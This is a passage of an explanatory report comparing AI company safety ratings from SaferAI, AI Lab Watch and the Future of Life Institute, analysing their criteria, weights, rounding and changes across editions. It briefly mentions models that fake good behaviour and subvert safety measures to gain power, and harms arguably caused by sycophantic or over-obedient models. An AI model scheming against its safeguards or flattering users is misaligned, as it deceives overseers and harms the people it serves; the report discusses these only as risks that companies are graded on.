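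Meta is also six points ahead on analysis and evaluation, while Google DeepMind is seven ahead on treatment. The differences cancel out, so that each company's first three scores add up to 70. Governance decides the order:

Meta: (23 + 27 + 20 + 15) ÷ 4 = 21.25

Google DeepMind: (22 + 21 + 27 + 12) ÷ 4 = 20.5

SaferAI reports these totals as 21% and 20%. The dimension scores are also rounded, so Meta's lead of three quarters of a percentage point is approximate. The lead comes from a dimension in which both companies score below the median.

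A more cautious mark on one criterion would remove it. Meta scored 50% on halting development because it commits to stopping if its safeguards fail, but the commitment applies only to a model that would "uniquely enable" a threat. If a grader gave 25% because of this condition, Meta's total would fall by 0.8 points.

Google DeepMind's low governance score also reflects a change in what the company discloses. In a scoring sheet from July 2025, the Future of Life Institute listed the company at 16% for governance, one point above Meta. That September, Google DeepMind released version 3.0 of its framework, which replaced the names of three internal councils with the phrase "appropriate governance function". SaferAI lowered the company's score for advice and challenge from 28% in July to 14% in the later study. This lowered Google DeepMind's overall score by about 0.7 points, almost all of Meta's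 lead. The councils may well still meet. SaferAI penalized the company for no longer telling the public which bodies are responsible. That omission makes Google DeepMind less transparent, but it is weak evidence that the company manages risk worse than Meta.

### From 2024 to 2026

SaferAI published its first ratings in October 2024. Its founder, Siméon Campos, said they would fill a gap until governments made such assessments themselves. Chow (2024) reported in *Some Top AI Labs Have 'Very Weak' Risk Management, Study Finds* that SaferAI gave each of six companies a score out of five. Anthropic scored 2.2, which SaferAI labelled "moderate". SaferAI rated OpenAI and Google DeepMind "weak" and Meta and Mistral "very weak". xAI scored zero because it had published almost nothing about risk management.

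The second edition, in July 2025, used percentages and the 65 criteria. According to TIME, no company was now rated better than "weak", and the ratings of both Anthropic and Google DeepMind had fallen.

| Company | October 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.2 out of 5 (44%) | 35% | 34% |
| OpenAI | "Weak" | 33% | 33% |
| Meta | 14% | 22% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | About twice Meta's score | 20% | 20% |
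| xAI | 0% | 18% | 16% |

SaferAI changed which documents it assessed between its first two editions, although Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) described the two editions as the same analysis. In 2024 it assessed all of a company's public documents, including system cards and research papers, but from 2025 it assessed only safety frameworks. Stelling and colleagues defend the change by arguing that a framework is a lasting commitment, while a paper may describe something a company did once. Their example is open-ended red teaming, which Anthropic described in 2022. Unless Anthropic's current policy mentions it, a grader can't tell whether the company still does it. Reading everything also favors companies that publish a lot.

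The change in criteria was bound to lower the score of a company such as Google DeepMind, whose research could earn credit in 2024 but not in 2025. Campos told TIME that the company scored low despite some good safety research, because it made few solid commitments in its policies. He also criticized it for releasing Gemini 2.5 without safety information, but the newer criteria don't measure that kind of conduct. Anthropic's policy changed as well as the criteria. Days before releasing its Claude 4 models, the company removed a commitment to have protections against insider threats in place for models of that level. To separate the effects of the two changes, SaferAI would have to rescore the 2024 frameworks using the 2025 criteria.

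The improvements at Meta and xAI are easier to interpret because both companies published frameworks in February 2025, xAI's as a draft, which gave SaferAI new commitments to score. The size of the improvements is still uncertain because SaferAI had also changed its criteria and scale.

Scores from July 2025 onward are more comparable because SaferAI kept its method fixed, but small changes still mean little. SaferAI scored the same version of Anthropic's policy in July and December, yet the total fell from 35% to 34%. In governance, graders read the same text differently, so the mark for naming who is responsible for each risk rose from 25% to 50%, and the mark for escalating incidents fell from 75% to 50%. These two changes cancelled out in the decision-making score, but either alone would have moved the total by about 0.4 points.

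The December study's figures predate the July 2026 update that the Future of Life Institute mentions, so they are partly out of date. For example, the 34% for Anthropic applies to a policy that the company has since replaced.

### Is the benchmark too demanding?

The highest score, 34%, could mean that the companies are doing badly or that SaferAI expects too much. Stelling and colleagues partly concede the second explanation, calling their benchmark "aspirational" and saying it doesn't describe current or achievable practice. They chose it because regulators and investors may expect AI companies to offer the same kind of assurance as other high-risk industries.

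The case against the benchmark is strongest for risk analysis, because a developer can't copy a reliable method of calculating the yearly probability of an AI-enabled attack if nobody has one. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) sets out unsolved problems at each stage of risk management, some specific to frontier AI. A developer that invented a figure to satisfy SaferAI would score higher but might mislead readers.

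SaferAI's reply is the peer ceiling, a score of 54% in which every part comes from a document that some company has already published. This is three times the median of 18%. beSpacific's *Are AI companies committed to a safe future?* quotes a similar ceiling, 53%, for the earlier edition, in which Anthropic scored 35%. The December study's summary also gives a figure of 51%, which results from using OpenAI's actual risk analysis score of 28% instead of the 39% ceiling for that dimension.

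The median company is missing 82 points. It could gain 36 of them, and reach the ceiling, by adopting commitments that its peers have made, but no company has shown how to earn the other 46. In governance, the typical company could go from 20% to 75% by copying its peers, which suggests that good practices exist and most developers haven't adopted them. In risk analysis, it could go only from 17% to 39%, and the lack of established methods is a more plausible excuse there.

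But some of the marks that no company has earned don't require new science. All twelve companies scored zero on three criteria. The first is a fully numerical risk tolerance, which is hard to produce. The second is a justification for any departure from the tolerances that other industries use. The third is a promise, which a company could make immediately, not to interfere with the findings of outside evaluators.

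A better objection to the ceiling itself is that a company far from the frontier can easily promise strict controls, because it may never build a model that triggers them. Sixteen of the 65 top marks come from outside the five developers that SaferAI considers leaders in capability (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI). Recalculating the ceiling from the marks of those five alone lowers it to about 48%. That is still 14 points above Anthropic's score, so most of SaferAI's argument still holds, and the leading developers could improve a good deal by adopting practices only from one another.

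The 54% ceiling doesn't establish that commitments taken from different companies would work together, or that those companies keep them. It is also not a passing score, since a company that copied every leading practice would still not have stated what probability of catastrophe it considers too high, and would score only 10% on finding unknown risks before release.

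## AI Lab Watch and its weighted scorecard

Zach Stein-Perlman, a blogger worried that powerful AI could cause an existential catastrophe, launched AI Lab Watch on April 30, 2024. He rebuilt it in May 2025 and stopped maintaining it that September. He worked alone and graded companies on a much wider range of conduct than SaferAI, where four researchers shared the work of grading a single kind of document. At the launch, Stein-Perlman (2024) called the project "unincorporated, unfunded" and "just me" in *Introducing AI Lab Watch*.

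He originally wanted the site to attract public attention. Weeks before the launch, he concluded that it wasn't on track to do so, and he released it largely to learn from readers whether to continue working on it. He also asked for help finding an institution to host it.

On May 26, 2025, Stein-Perlman announced a new scorecard to replace the old one. He had redone the content from scratch, and Lightcone, the nonprofit behind the forum LessWrong, had designed the pages. Visitors could click on any score to see the details.

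### From a list of actions to a percentage

Stein-Perlman listed actions that AI companies should take to avert a catastrophe, collected public information on what each company was doing, and scored each company on every action. He grouped these criteria into seven categories and weighted both the criteria and the categories. Each weight reflected how important the item currently was for safety and how much could be learned about it from the criteria. The 6% weight for planning could therefore mean that he thought planning mattered little, or that outsiders could see little of it.

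The table shows how the weights produced Anthropic's total in July 2025.

| Category | What a company should do | Weight | Anthropic's score | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Test whether models have dangerous capabilities or are close to having them | 27% | 44% | 11.88 |
| Scheming risk prevention | Prepare for models that fake good behaviour and subvert safety measures to gain power | 21% | 3% | 0.63 |
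| Boosting safety research | Publish research on extreme risks; give outside researchers deep access to models, and mentoring | 14% | 68% | 9.52 |
| Misuse prevention | Prepare to prevent catastrophic misuse once models make it possible | 12% | 12% | 1.44 |
| Preparation for extreme security | Prepare to protect model weights and code from the most capable attackers in the world | 12% | 3% | 0.36 |
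| Risk information sharing | Share information on incidents, risks and capabilities | 8% | 35% | 2.80 |
| Planning | Plan for dangerous capabilities arriving soon and safety proving difficult | 6% | 14% | 0.84 |
| Total | | 100% | | 27.47 |

The published total was 27%. Boosting safety research, a category with only 14% of the weight, contributed 9.52 points, over a third of the total. Published research accounts for at most those 9.52 points, and probably fewer, because the category also covers help for outside researchers.

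SaferAI stopped giving credit for research papers that same year. Stein-Perlman counted them because one company's research can make another company's models safer. That is a good reason to reward publishing, but a company can earn the points without using its own research.

Anthropic gained almost nothing from the scheming and extreme security categories, which together made up a third of the scorecard's weight. No company scored above 8% on scheming or 5% on extreme security. Both categories concern preparations for models more powerful than those of 2025, so the low scores are evidence that companies weren't getting ready for such models, but not that the models already on sale were dangerous.

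These were the totals on July 13, 2025:

| Company | Total | Points from boosting research | Points from the other six categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 27% | 9.5 | 18.0 |
| Google DeepMind | 21% | 7.8 | 13.2 |
| OpenAI | 17% | 5.2 | 12.2 |
| Meta | 5% | 3.9 | 0.7 |
| xAI | 3% | 0 | 2.9 |
| Microsoft | 3% | 2.1 | 0.8 |
| DeepSeek | 1% | 1.1 | 0.4 |

The last two columns use rounded category scores, so they don't always add up to the published total. Meta and Microsoft got most of their few points from research. Without that category, xAI would have overtaken Meta for fourth place, but the top three would have kept their order. In the five categories with the most weight, no company's score moved by more than five percentage points between July and the last version of the site.

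A heavily weighted category could still have little effect on the ranking if companies scored similarly in it. Scheming risk prevention had the second-largest weight, but only six percentage points separated the best company from the worst, a difference of 1.3 points in the total score. In the category for boosting safety research, the gap was 68 percentage points, or 9.5 points in the total.

The order of the leading companies depended more on their marks within the categories than on the weights. With equal weights for all seven categories, Anthropic would still have come first with about 26%, followed by Google DeepMind with 20% and OpenAI with 15%.

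A company that matched the best score in every category would have reached only 29%, two points above Anthropic. In every category except research, Stein-Perlman clearly thought that even the best company was doing well under half of what it should. SaferAI's similar figure of 54% is not directly comparable, because it combines the best marks on individual criteria rather than whole categories.

### Doubts about the numbers

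Stein-Perlman wrote on the front page, "I endorse the words more than the numbers," and called the weights and the marks on particular criteria largely judgment calls. When he announced the rebuilt site in *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety* (2025), he said he mostly saw it as a collection of information.

One reader asked why, in that case, the site had so many numbers. He replied that they were "much better than nothing" and better than any existing substitute, and that a more conservative design would leave out real information. One of the site's designers argued more practically that the numbers helped visitors find the interesting parts of what would otherwise be a huge amount of prose. Those parts were usually where companies' scores differed most or were especially high or low.

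Another reader liked the breakdown of each company's position but thought it silly to base a percentage on guesswork, and asked what 100%, 50% or 37% would mean. Only 100% has a clear meaning, which is that the company does everything on the list. A company could score 49% with full marks for risk assessment, research and information sharing and zero for everything else, leaving it with no preparations against scheming models, catastrophic misuse or theft. Another company could get the same score by doing about half of everything. The designer's argument still holds despite this objection, since a number can be a useful guide to the evidence even if it's a poor measure of safety.

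Security was especially hard to score. Readers of the 2024 version thought its security scores seemed to rank the companies in the wrong order, because Google had much more experience protecting valuable systems than OpenAI or Anthropic. Stein-Perlman had the same impression, but said the quality of a company's security was hard to measure with objective criteria and public information. In July 2025 Google DeepMind led the rebuilt security category, but only by two percentage points.

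With a single grader, it's also impossible to measure how much a mark depends on who gave it. In *Zach Stein-Perlman's Shortform*, a running page of short forum posts, he called Anthropic the best frontier lab on safety and the one most likely to listen to him. His scorecard matches that opinion, perhaps because both reflect the same evidence, but a second person's marks would have been a useful check.

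In a reply to another forum user, Akash, in *Akash's Shortform*, he said he would rather people thought of such work as evaluation than as criticism, partly because it often helps to notice what companies do well.

### Do the companies' tests support their conclusions?

Risk assessment had the largest weight on the scorecard, and Stein-Perlman built a second site, AI Safety Claims Analysis, to examine it more closely. He introduced the site in *New website analyzing AI companies' model evals* (2025), where he said he knew of almost no other analysis of the companies' tests for dangerous capabilities. The site was in beta, and he expected to add much more to it.

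That June, Stein-Perlman set out his main argument in AI Lab Watch's *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*. Before a release, a company tests whether its model could, for example, help someone make a biological weapon. It then publishes the results and concludes that the model isn't too dangerous. To accept this conclusion, readers need to know which results would have indicated danger and whether the tests brought out everything the model could do. He found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic usually didn't give readers enough information on either point.

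For example, when OpenAI reported its biological tests of its model o3, it wrote that several of them put its models "on the cusp" of its High threshold for biological weapons, which concerns help for beginners. Four of the tests covered biological knowledge and troubleshooting. On one, o3 did so well that OpenAI said the test was "reaching saturation", meaning it would soon be too easy to be informative. On the other three, o3 matched or substantially outperformed human experts. Stein-Perlman thought these results suggested that o3 had the dangerous capability. OpenAI didn't explain why it concluded otherwise, or what results would have changed its mind.

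OpenAI may still have been right, because a model that answers questions better than an expert won't necessarily get a beginner through months of laboratory work. But if that was OpenAI's reasoning, it should have said so and given some evidence of how well test scores predict practical help.

Stein-Perlman also argued that the companies were underestimating their models because they were poor at elicitation, which means getting a model to perform at its best in a test. Meta ran a set of cybersecurity tests without letting its models reason step by step or use tools. When other researchers allowed both, the score on one test rose from 5% to 100%. Google DeepMind's score on its only test of AI research ability rose from about 0.15 to about 0.72 after the company recalculated it to give the model several attempts.

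He wrote that the model in Meta's tests did not have dangerous cyber capabilities, although Meta's reason for thinking so was wrong. He also called his examples of bad elicitation cherry-picked, because the companies published too little for a systematic analysis. The examples are strong evidence that elicitation can change a result completely, but they don't tell us much about how often it did.

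Stein-Perlman thought that companies could easily explain how they interpreted their results, while better elicitation and real accountability would take more effort. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) later examined part of the problem more systematically, assessing three model reports from spring 2025 against the criteria of STREAM, a framework for reporting such evaluations. These fixed criteria cover less than Stein-Perlman's essay did, but other people can apply them to later reports.

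### When a one-person tracker stops

In September 2025 Stein-Perlman added a notice to the front page saying that he was no longer maintaining the site and might return or hand it to someone else. He gave no reason there. The closest thing to an explanation comes from the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2025), who wrote in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* that Stein-Perlman was not accepting funding because he was uncertain whether the site was the best thing for him to work on.

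Stein-Perlman has since described his work as prioritization research for longtermist philanthropy, which means working out where donors can do the most for the long-term future. The groups he has recommended to donors include The Midas Project, which runs its own tracker.

Money doesn't seem to have been the main obstacle. Mowshowitz rated the site's funding needs as low and had found the work useful several times. He also said that Siméon Campos was stepping down as SaferAI's leader to start a company. But SaferAI had other staff and a written method, and it updated its ratings the following July.

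Someone else could take over AI Lab Watch's categories and weights, but continuing the scores would be harder because so many of them were one person's judgments. If Anthropic's 44% for risk assessment became 35% under a new grader, readers wouldn't know whether the company had got worse or the grader was stricter, unless the new grader had first rescored the 2025 evidence.

The site also had reference pages that nobody is now responsible for updating. Stein-Perlman kept one on the companies' promises and others on integrity incidents and lobbying. He had said in AI Lab Watch's *AI companies' commitments* that he intended to keep the promises page up to date. His last newsletter, *AI companies' policy advocacy (Sep 2025)* (2025), drew on the lobbying page to compare the companies' positions on AI laws. For example, Anthropic supported California's SB 53, while OpenAI opposed it. The Future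 of Life Institute used the site for part of its evidence on safety research, so it also lost a source of new material.

Stein-Perlman stopped just as the companies' safety arguments were changing. In a newsletter from that summer, summarised in Reletter's *AI Lab Watch* listing, he observed that the companies used to say their models lacked dangerous capabilities but had begun to rely on safeguards instead. Judging the newer argument requires checking whether the safeguards would hold against a determined attacker. He had tentatively planned to expand AI Safety Claims Analysis to cover such arguments.

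A new tracker could rebuild the lists from public records, but it would take longer to replace someone who has read each company's reports as they came out. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it said that one of its biology tests, based on the LAB-Bench benchmark, had become so easy that it could no longer rule out dangerous capabilities. Stein-Perlman noticed that Anthropic didn't repeat or mention this warning for Claude 4. Anthropic said only that the new models were below the test's threshold, so someone who read only that report would have had no reason to doubt the test.

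## The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from AI and other powerful technologies. Its AI Safety Index gives companies letter grades based on the judgment of a panel of experts, whereas AI Lab Watch depended on one person's judgment. The institute hopes the grades will create "reputational pressure" on companies that competition might otherwise push to put profit before safety. The index's first edition came out in December 2024, and the fourth, Summer 2026, came out in July 2026.

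### From evidence to grade

The institute chooses companies mainly by how capable their models are. For Summer 2026 it consulted Arena, a public leaderboard of AI models, considered which companies were still investing in frontier systems, and made sure to cover North America, Europe and Asia. It chose Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, the French company Mistral, and the Chinese companies Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek. DeepSeek had no model in the leaderboard's top ten, but the institute kept it for one more edition because the company was still investing in advanced research. The institute had made the same kind of exception for Meta in the previous edition.

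Staff then gather evidence on 37 indicators in six domains.

| Domain | Indicators | What they cover |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 6 | Tests for dangerous capabilities, outside testing, rewards for people who find flaws |
| Current harms | 9 | Safety benchmarks, watermarks, privacy, serious incidents, military use |
| Safety frameworks | 4 | The four parts of risk management in SaferAI's ratings |
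| Existential safety | 4 | Plans and research for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities |
| Governance and accountability | 4 | Legal structure, whistleblowing policies and how the company treats whistleblowers |
| Information sharing | 10 | Openness about models and incidents, voluntary commitments, lobbying |

The evidence for the Summer 2026 index runs to June 3 and comes from company documents, research papers, benchmark results and journalism. The institute also sent the companies a survey of 35 questions, many of them about whistleblowing. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered it. This time the institute asked about each company's financial and other ties to its outside testers, so that reviewers could judge the testers' independence.

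Staff compile the material into grading sheets that show the companies side by side. The entries on biological and chemical weapons vary widely. Anthropic had nine biology experts and two chemistry experts probe Claude Opus 4.7, and concluded that the model needed strong protections. OpenAI compared GPT-5.5 with PhD-level scientists on several tests and treated it as having reached the High threshold. Meta found that its model Muse Spark posed a high risk without safeguards and a moderate or lower risk with them. xAI published test results for Grok 4.1 but didn't assign it a risk level. For DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral, the entry is "Not Mentioned".

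Seven reviewers volunteered to grade this evidence. They include Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley; Yi Zeng, who heads an AI safety institute in Beijing; and Sneha Revanur, the founder of the youth-led advocacy group Encode. Each reviewer grades only the domains that match their expertise and gives every company one letter grade per domain.

The letter grades refer to absolute standards, so every company could fail. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index 2024* (2024), the first edition, set out such a scale for risk assessment. A company earned an A if it understood all the risks of its systems in detail and had outsiders verify its work, a C if it made a serious effort with notable limitations, and an F if it had not seriously engaged with risk assessment.

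The institute sets no weights within a domain, so each reviewer decides how much incidents, for example, should count relative to benchmarks. It converts the letter grades to numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ down to 0.7 for a D- and 0 for an F. It averages the reviewers' grades in each domain, then averages the six domain scores to get the overall score.

Because the index weights its domains equally, an indicator counts for much less in a domain that has many of them. If reviewers gave equal weight to every indicator within a domain, each of the four governance indicators would make up about 4.2% of the total score, and each of the ten information-sharing indicators about 1.7%.

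This process resembles the expert survey that Alaga and colleagues proposed for grading safety frameworks, but uses a much smaller panel than they recommended. The institute keeps individual grades confidential and doesn't publish their spread, so a C could mean that every panelist gave a C or that half gave an A and half an F.

### The Summer 2026 grades

| Company | Score | Grade | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
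|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
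| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

Anthropic leads largely because of its grades in governance, where it is a full grade ahead of OpenAI, and in current harms and information sharing. It is the only company that publishes both its system prompts (the standing instructions it gives its models) and a specification of how the models should behave. All three leaders got a C+ in risk assessment, but the institute calls OpenAI the best of them because it tests for a broader range of risks.

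Existential safety was the weakest domain. The institute says in its written findings that no company scored above C- there, but the highest grade in its table is D+.

Mistral failed five domains and came last. It had published no safety framework, and reviewers found it more dismissive of frontier risks than the other companies. It had signed the EU's Code of Practice, which requires a framework, but this did little for its grades.

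### Why the letters don't add up to the score

Averaging Anthropic's six letters gives a lower total than the published 2.66:

(2.3 + 2.7 + 2.7 + 1.3 + 3.0 + 3.3) ÷ 6 = 2.55

The difference comes from rounding. The institute calculates the total from the exact domain scores, but rounds each one down to a letter grade. It didn't print the exact domain scores for Summer 2026, but it did for Winter 2025. In that edition, it converted Anthropic's 2.65 for safety frameworks to a C+, worth 2.3, even though 2.65 is much closer to a B-, and its 1.22 for existential safety to a D.

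An F is the least precise grade, because it covers every score below 0.7. Z.ai's letter grades average 0.57, but its published score is 0.88. The letter averages also place Alibaba Cloud above Z.ai, although Z.ai's published score is 0.01 points higher.

The institute rounds the overall scores down too. If it rounded to the nearest letter grade, Anthropic would have a B- and Mistral would be the only company with an F. The rounding rule doesn't affect the ranking, but two of the edition's most quotable results depend on it: no company scored above a C+, and three companies failed.

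A small change in score can change a company's letter grade if the score is near a boundary. OpenAI's score fell from 2.31 in Winter 2025 to 2.28 in Summer 2026. A C+ starts at 2.3, so its grade fell to a C, although the institute's text still calls the new score a C+. Google DeepMind's score fell more than twice as much, from 2.08 to 2.01, but its grade stayed at C.

If one reviewer in a domain with four reviewers raised OpenAI's grade by a single step, such as from C to C+, its total score would rise by between 0.01 and 0.02. Two such changes would probably have kept its overall grade at C+. The panel had also changed since Winter 2025, so OpenAI's lower grade is not evidence that its practices got worse.

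### What the reviewers criticized

The panel's main complaint about existential safety was that no company had a credible plan for controlling the systems it was trying to build. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind scored higher than the rest because they had done more safety research and supported more outside researchers. David Krueger, a reviewer from the University of Montreal, called the lack of progress towards credible plans "scandalous" in a comment published by the Future of Life Institute.

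Some reviewers also doubted that the companies were doing the right research. One argued against relying mainly on interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, because "detection is not prevention". A company that finds a dangerous tendency still has to act on it. The objection is weaker if the company would hold back a model because of what it found, but whether it would do so depends on who in the company can make that decision.

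A reviewer made a similar argument about alignment, the effort to make models behave as people intend. Some of the worst harms so far, including suicides and cyberattacks, arguably happened because models were too sycophantic or obedient. This point applies to any company that measures alignment by how well a model follows instructions, though a company could reply that a properly aligned model would have refused in those cases.

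In risk assessment, reviewers found three gaps at nearly every company:

- **Human uplift trials.** These compare how well people carry out a dangerous task with and without a model's help. Reviewers found that no company had run one on the flagship model the institute assessed, although the grading sheet lists preliminary results from an outside laboratory's trial among Google DeepMind's evidence.
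- **Independent review.** Almost no company had outsiders check its own safety tests. Where outsiders did run tests, the developer sometimes paid them.
- **Internal use.** Companies often use new models themselves before releasing them. OpenAI was the only one to disclose how its outside testing related to this period, and it indicated that the testing finished only after staff had been using the model widely.

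The last gap is easy to miss because the index focuses on tests before public release. A model that staff use to write code or do research could cause damage before any customer sees it. OpenAI's disclosure exposed it to criticism that its less open competitors avoided, though it tied for the highest grade in the domain.

Reviewers judged Anthropic's safety framework the most detailed, but found that companies' thresholds were rarely numerical and that it was often unclear who could enforce them. OpenAI's leadership can override its Safety Advisory Group. Google DeepMind hasn't made clear which internal body could stop a release without senior executives' agreement. Meta's framework gives its board no power over releases, and xAI's doesn't say who decides on them. Four companies had also weakened their pledges to pause.

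On governance, reviewers found that several companies' treatment of whistleblowers didn't match their policies. Meta had a reasonable policy but lost marks for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, which forbids someone to criticize the company. Reviewers disagreed about DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, which had no record at all. Some found nothing to assess, while others noted that nobody had reported retaliation there. All three got an F, while Alibaba Cloud, which had a documented case of retaliation against a whistleblower, got a D-. A company that reveals nothing can apparently score lower than one with a bad record and some evidence of good practice.

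### Four editions

| Edition | Companies | Indicators | Reviewers | Companies that answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 6 | 42 | 7 | 2 |
| Summer 2025 | 7, adding DeepSeek | 33 | 6 | 3 |
| Winter 2025 | 8, adding Alibaba Cloud | 35 | 8 | 5 |
| Summer 2026 | 9, adding Mistral | 37 | 7 | 5 |

Only Russell, Krueger, Revanur and Tegan Maharaj of HEC Montréal have served on every panel. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, left after the first edition because he lacked time. Before the Summer 2026 edition, Dylan Hadfield-Menell of MIT and Jessica Newman of Berkeley left the panel, and Robert Trager of Oxford joined.

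The overall scores have changed as follows:

| Company | December 2024 | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.13 | 2.64 | 2.67 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 1.32 | 2.10 | 2.31 | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.55 | 1.76 | 2.08 | 2.01 |
| Meta | 0.65 | 1.06 | 1.10 | 1.32 |
| xAI | 0.75 | 1.23 | 1.17 | 0.65 |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | 1.11 | 0.62 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| DeepSeek | – | 0.37 | 1.02 | 0.47 |
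| Alibaba Cloud | – | – | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| Mistral | – | – | – | 0.33 |

The first column is the hardest to compare with the others, because the Future of Life Institute redesigned the index before the Summer 2025 edition. It cut the survey from 85 questions to 34, replaced some of the benchmarks and moved lobbying from the transparency domain to the governance domain. Lobbying had counted heavily against OpenAI in the first edition. After the move, OpenAI's score for information sharing rose from 0.88 to 3.0. Information sharing and current harms, which also had new indicators, account for about three quarters of OpenAI's overall rise.

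Some of that improvement reflected changes at OpenAI, which had refused to support the first edition but answered the survey for the second. Reviewers also praised the company's detailed specification of how its models should behave. Separating the effect of OpenAI's changes from that of the index's redesign would require regrading the 2024 evidence under the 2025 rules.

The Winter 2025 index moved lobbying back to the information sharing category. OpenAI's governance score rose from 1.70 to 2.54, while Anthropic's, which had benefited from the company's support for AI laws, fell from 3.70 to 2.82. Again, other things had also changed. For example, OpenAI had completed its restructuring, and one reviewer thought the result "far better than expected".

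The last two editions are the easiest to compare, since the institute kept all 35 indicators and added only two, both on current harms. But the same indicators can still produce different grades. Scores for risk assessment fell below 2.7 for both Anthropic (from 3.18) and OpenAI (from 3.00). There is no new lapse in the published comments big enough to explain this. The new panel may have been stricter, or it may have expected more testing of more powerful models.

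A higher letter grade can also mean very little. Anthropic's grade for safety frameworks rose from C+ to B-, though its score could have risen by as little as 0.05 and one reviewer thought its retreat on pausing had undermined safety frameworks throughout the industry. Its grade for existential safety rose to D+ after a D in the previous two editions, but this only matched its grade from 2024.

### Meta's rise and xAI's fall

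Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that Meta rose from sixth to fourth in the latest edition and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. The ranks make Meta's improvement look bigger than it was. Its score rose by 0.22, but it would have come fourth even with its old score of 1.10, because xAI and Z.ai, which had been just ahead of it, both dropped below 0.9.

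There is still good evidence that Meta improved. For the Summer 2025 edition, the institute found only minimal details and no numerical results from Meta's tests of Llama 4 for chemical, biological and cyber risks. A year later, Meta's safety report on Muse Spark covered those risks in more than 30 pages. Reviewers also credited it with strong threat modelling and noted that the company had begun to take extreme risks more seriously after a change of leadership. Meta also answered the survey for the first time, which is one of the index's indicators. Its grade fell only for current harms, from D+ to D-.

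xAI's drop of 0.52 points is too large to be an effect of rounding. About a third of it came from information sharing, where its grade fell from C to D. In Winter 2025, reviewers had credited xAI for releasing its system prompt and for Elon Musk's warnings about extreme risks. In 2026 they focused on the difference between what Musk said and what the company did, and on its silence about most policy questions.

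Part of the fall reflects missing information. xAI had answered every earlier survey, and in Winter 2025 it described who handled whistleblowing reports and how it protected the people who made them. It didn't answer the 2026 survey, and its governance grade fell from D to F. xAI may have kept the same protections, but reviewers no longer had its description of them.

Reviewers criticized xAI over new reports that people had used its chatbot Grok to create sexual images, including of minors. This had little effect on xAI's total score, because its score for current harms was already only 0.57 in Winter 2025 and could hardly go lower.

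### How the index treats Chinese companies

Both Chinese companies in the Summer 2025 edition failed, and the institute acknowledged in that edition that its method was "rather Western-centric". The method gave credit for self-regulation and information sharing, which are less prominent in Chinese corporate culture. Chinese companies also had less reason to regulate themselves because their government already had rules for generative AI.

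For the Winter 2025 edition, the institute added a summary of the relevant Chinese rules to the evidence for each domain. The summary separated national laws from local ones, and both from voluntary standards, drafts and policy guidance. Chinese regulators refer to the voluntary standards when deciding whether a company has complied with binding rules. Reviewers could decide how much credit to give companies for following the law. Yi Zeng, who works in Beijing, joined the panel for the same edition.

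Scores for the Chinese companies rose sharply. DeepSeek went from 0.37 to 1.02 overall and from 0 to 1.74 for information sharing. Reviewers gave credit for China's compulsory labels on AI-generated content and its incident-reporting rules. The new legal summaries may not explain the whole increase, because DeepSeek's staff had also become more outspoken about frontier risks and Z.ai had let outside testers publish their results without censorship.

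Most of DeepSeek's gain disappeared in Summer 2026, although the institute kept the summaries and added several American state laws for comparison. All three Chinese companies got an F for risk assessment. Chinese regulation does little to excuse these grades, because China had no binding national rules on frontier risks or how to assess them. A draft standard in Shanghai listed self-replication and help with biological weapons among the possible dangers, but the specific testing it required was for cyberattacks.

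Reviewers described relying entirely on government guidance as "complete passivity" in the face of highly advanced AI. That criticism is reasonable when the government has no binding rules on the danger in question, but less convincing for harms that Chinese law covers. Chinese regulators can suspend a service or fine a company up to 5% of its turnover, so a legal duty to label content may well be more reliable than an American company's voluntary promise.

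The institute discounts legal compliance to some extent, commenting that the Chinese companies' ratings largely reflect their regulatory environment "rather than independent safety leadership". This makes sense if the index measures a company's own initiative. But if it measures how well the public is protected, it shouldn't matter whether a company adopted a safeguard voluntarily or because the law required it.

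### The limits of the evidence

The institute acknowledges several weaknesses in its method. Reviewers can't assess how much companies spend on protecting their model weights, because companies rarely disclose it. A healthy safety culture may go unrewarded because it is hard to document. Reviewers' backgrounds influence their grades, and the grades are less consistent because reviewers can weight indicators differently.

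Of the index's domains, current harms has the widest gap between what its name suggests and what it covers. Four of its nine indicators concern benchmarks, and one reviewer regarded passing them as "basic functionality". The domain had no indicator for serious incidents until the institute added one in Summer 2026. Reviewers can now consider cases such as the wrongful-death lawsuit that Adam Raine's family brought against OpenAI, or a $375 million jury finding against Meta over children's safety.

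The other new indicator covers military use. The 2024 edition had a similar one, but the institute left it out of both 2025 editions. Reviewers applied the new indicator unevenly. They explicitly counted military work against only Anthropic, citing a reported link between its AI and a strike on a school in Minab, Iran, although OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had reversed earlier bans on military use, and xAI and Mistral were seeking defence work. Anthropic still got the highest grade in the domain.

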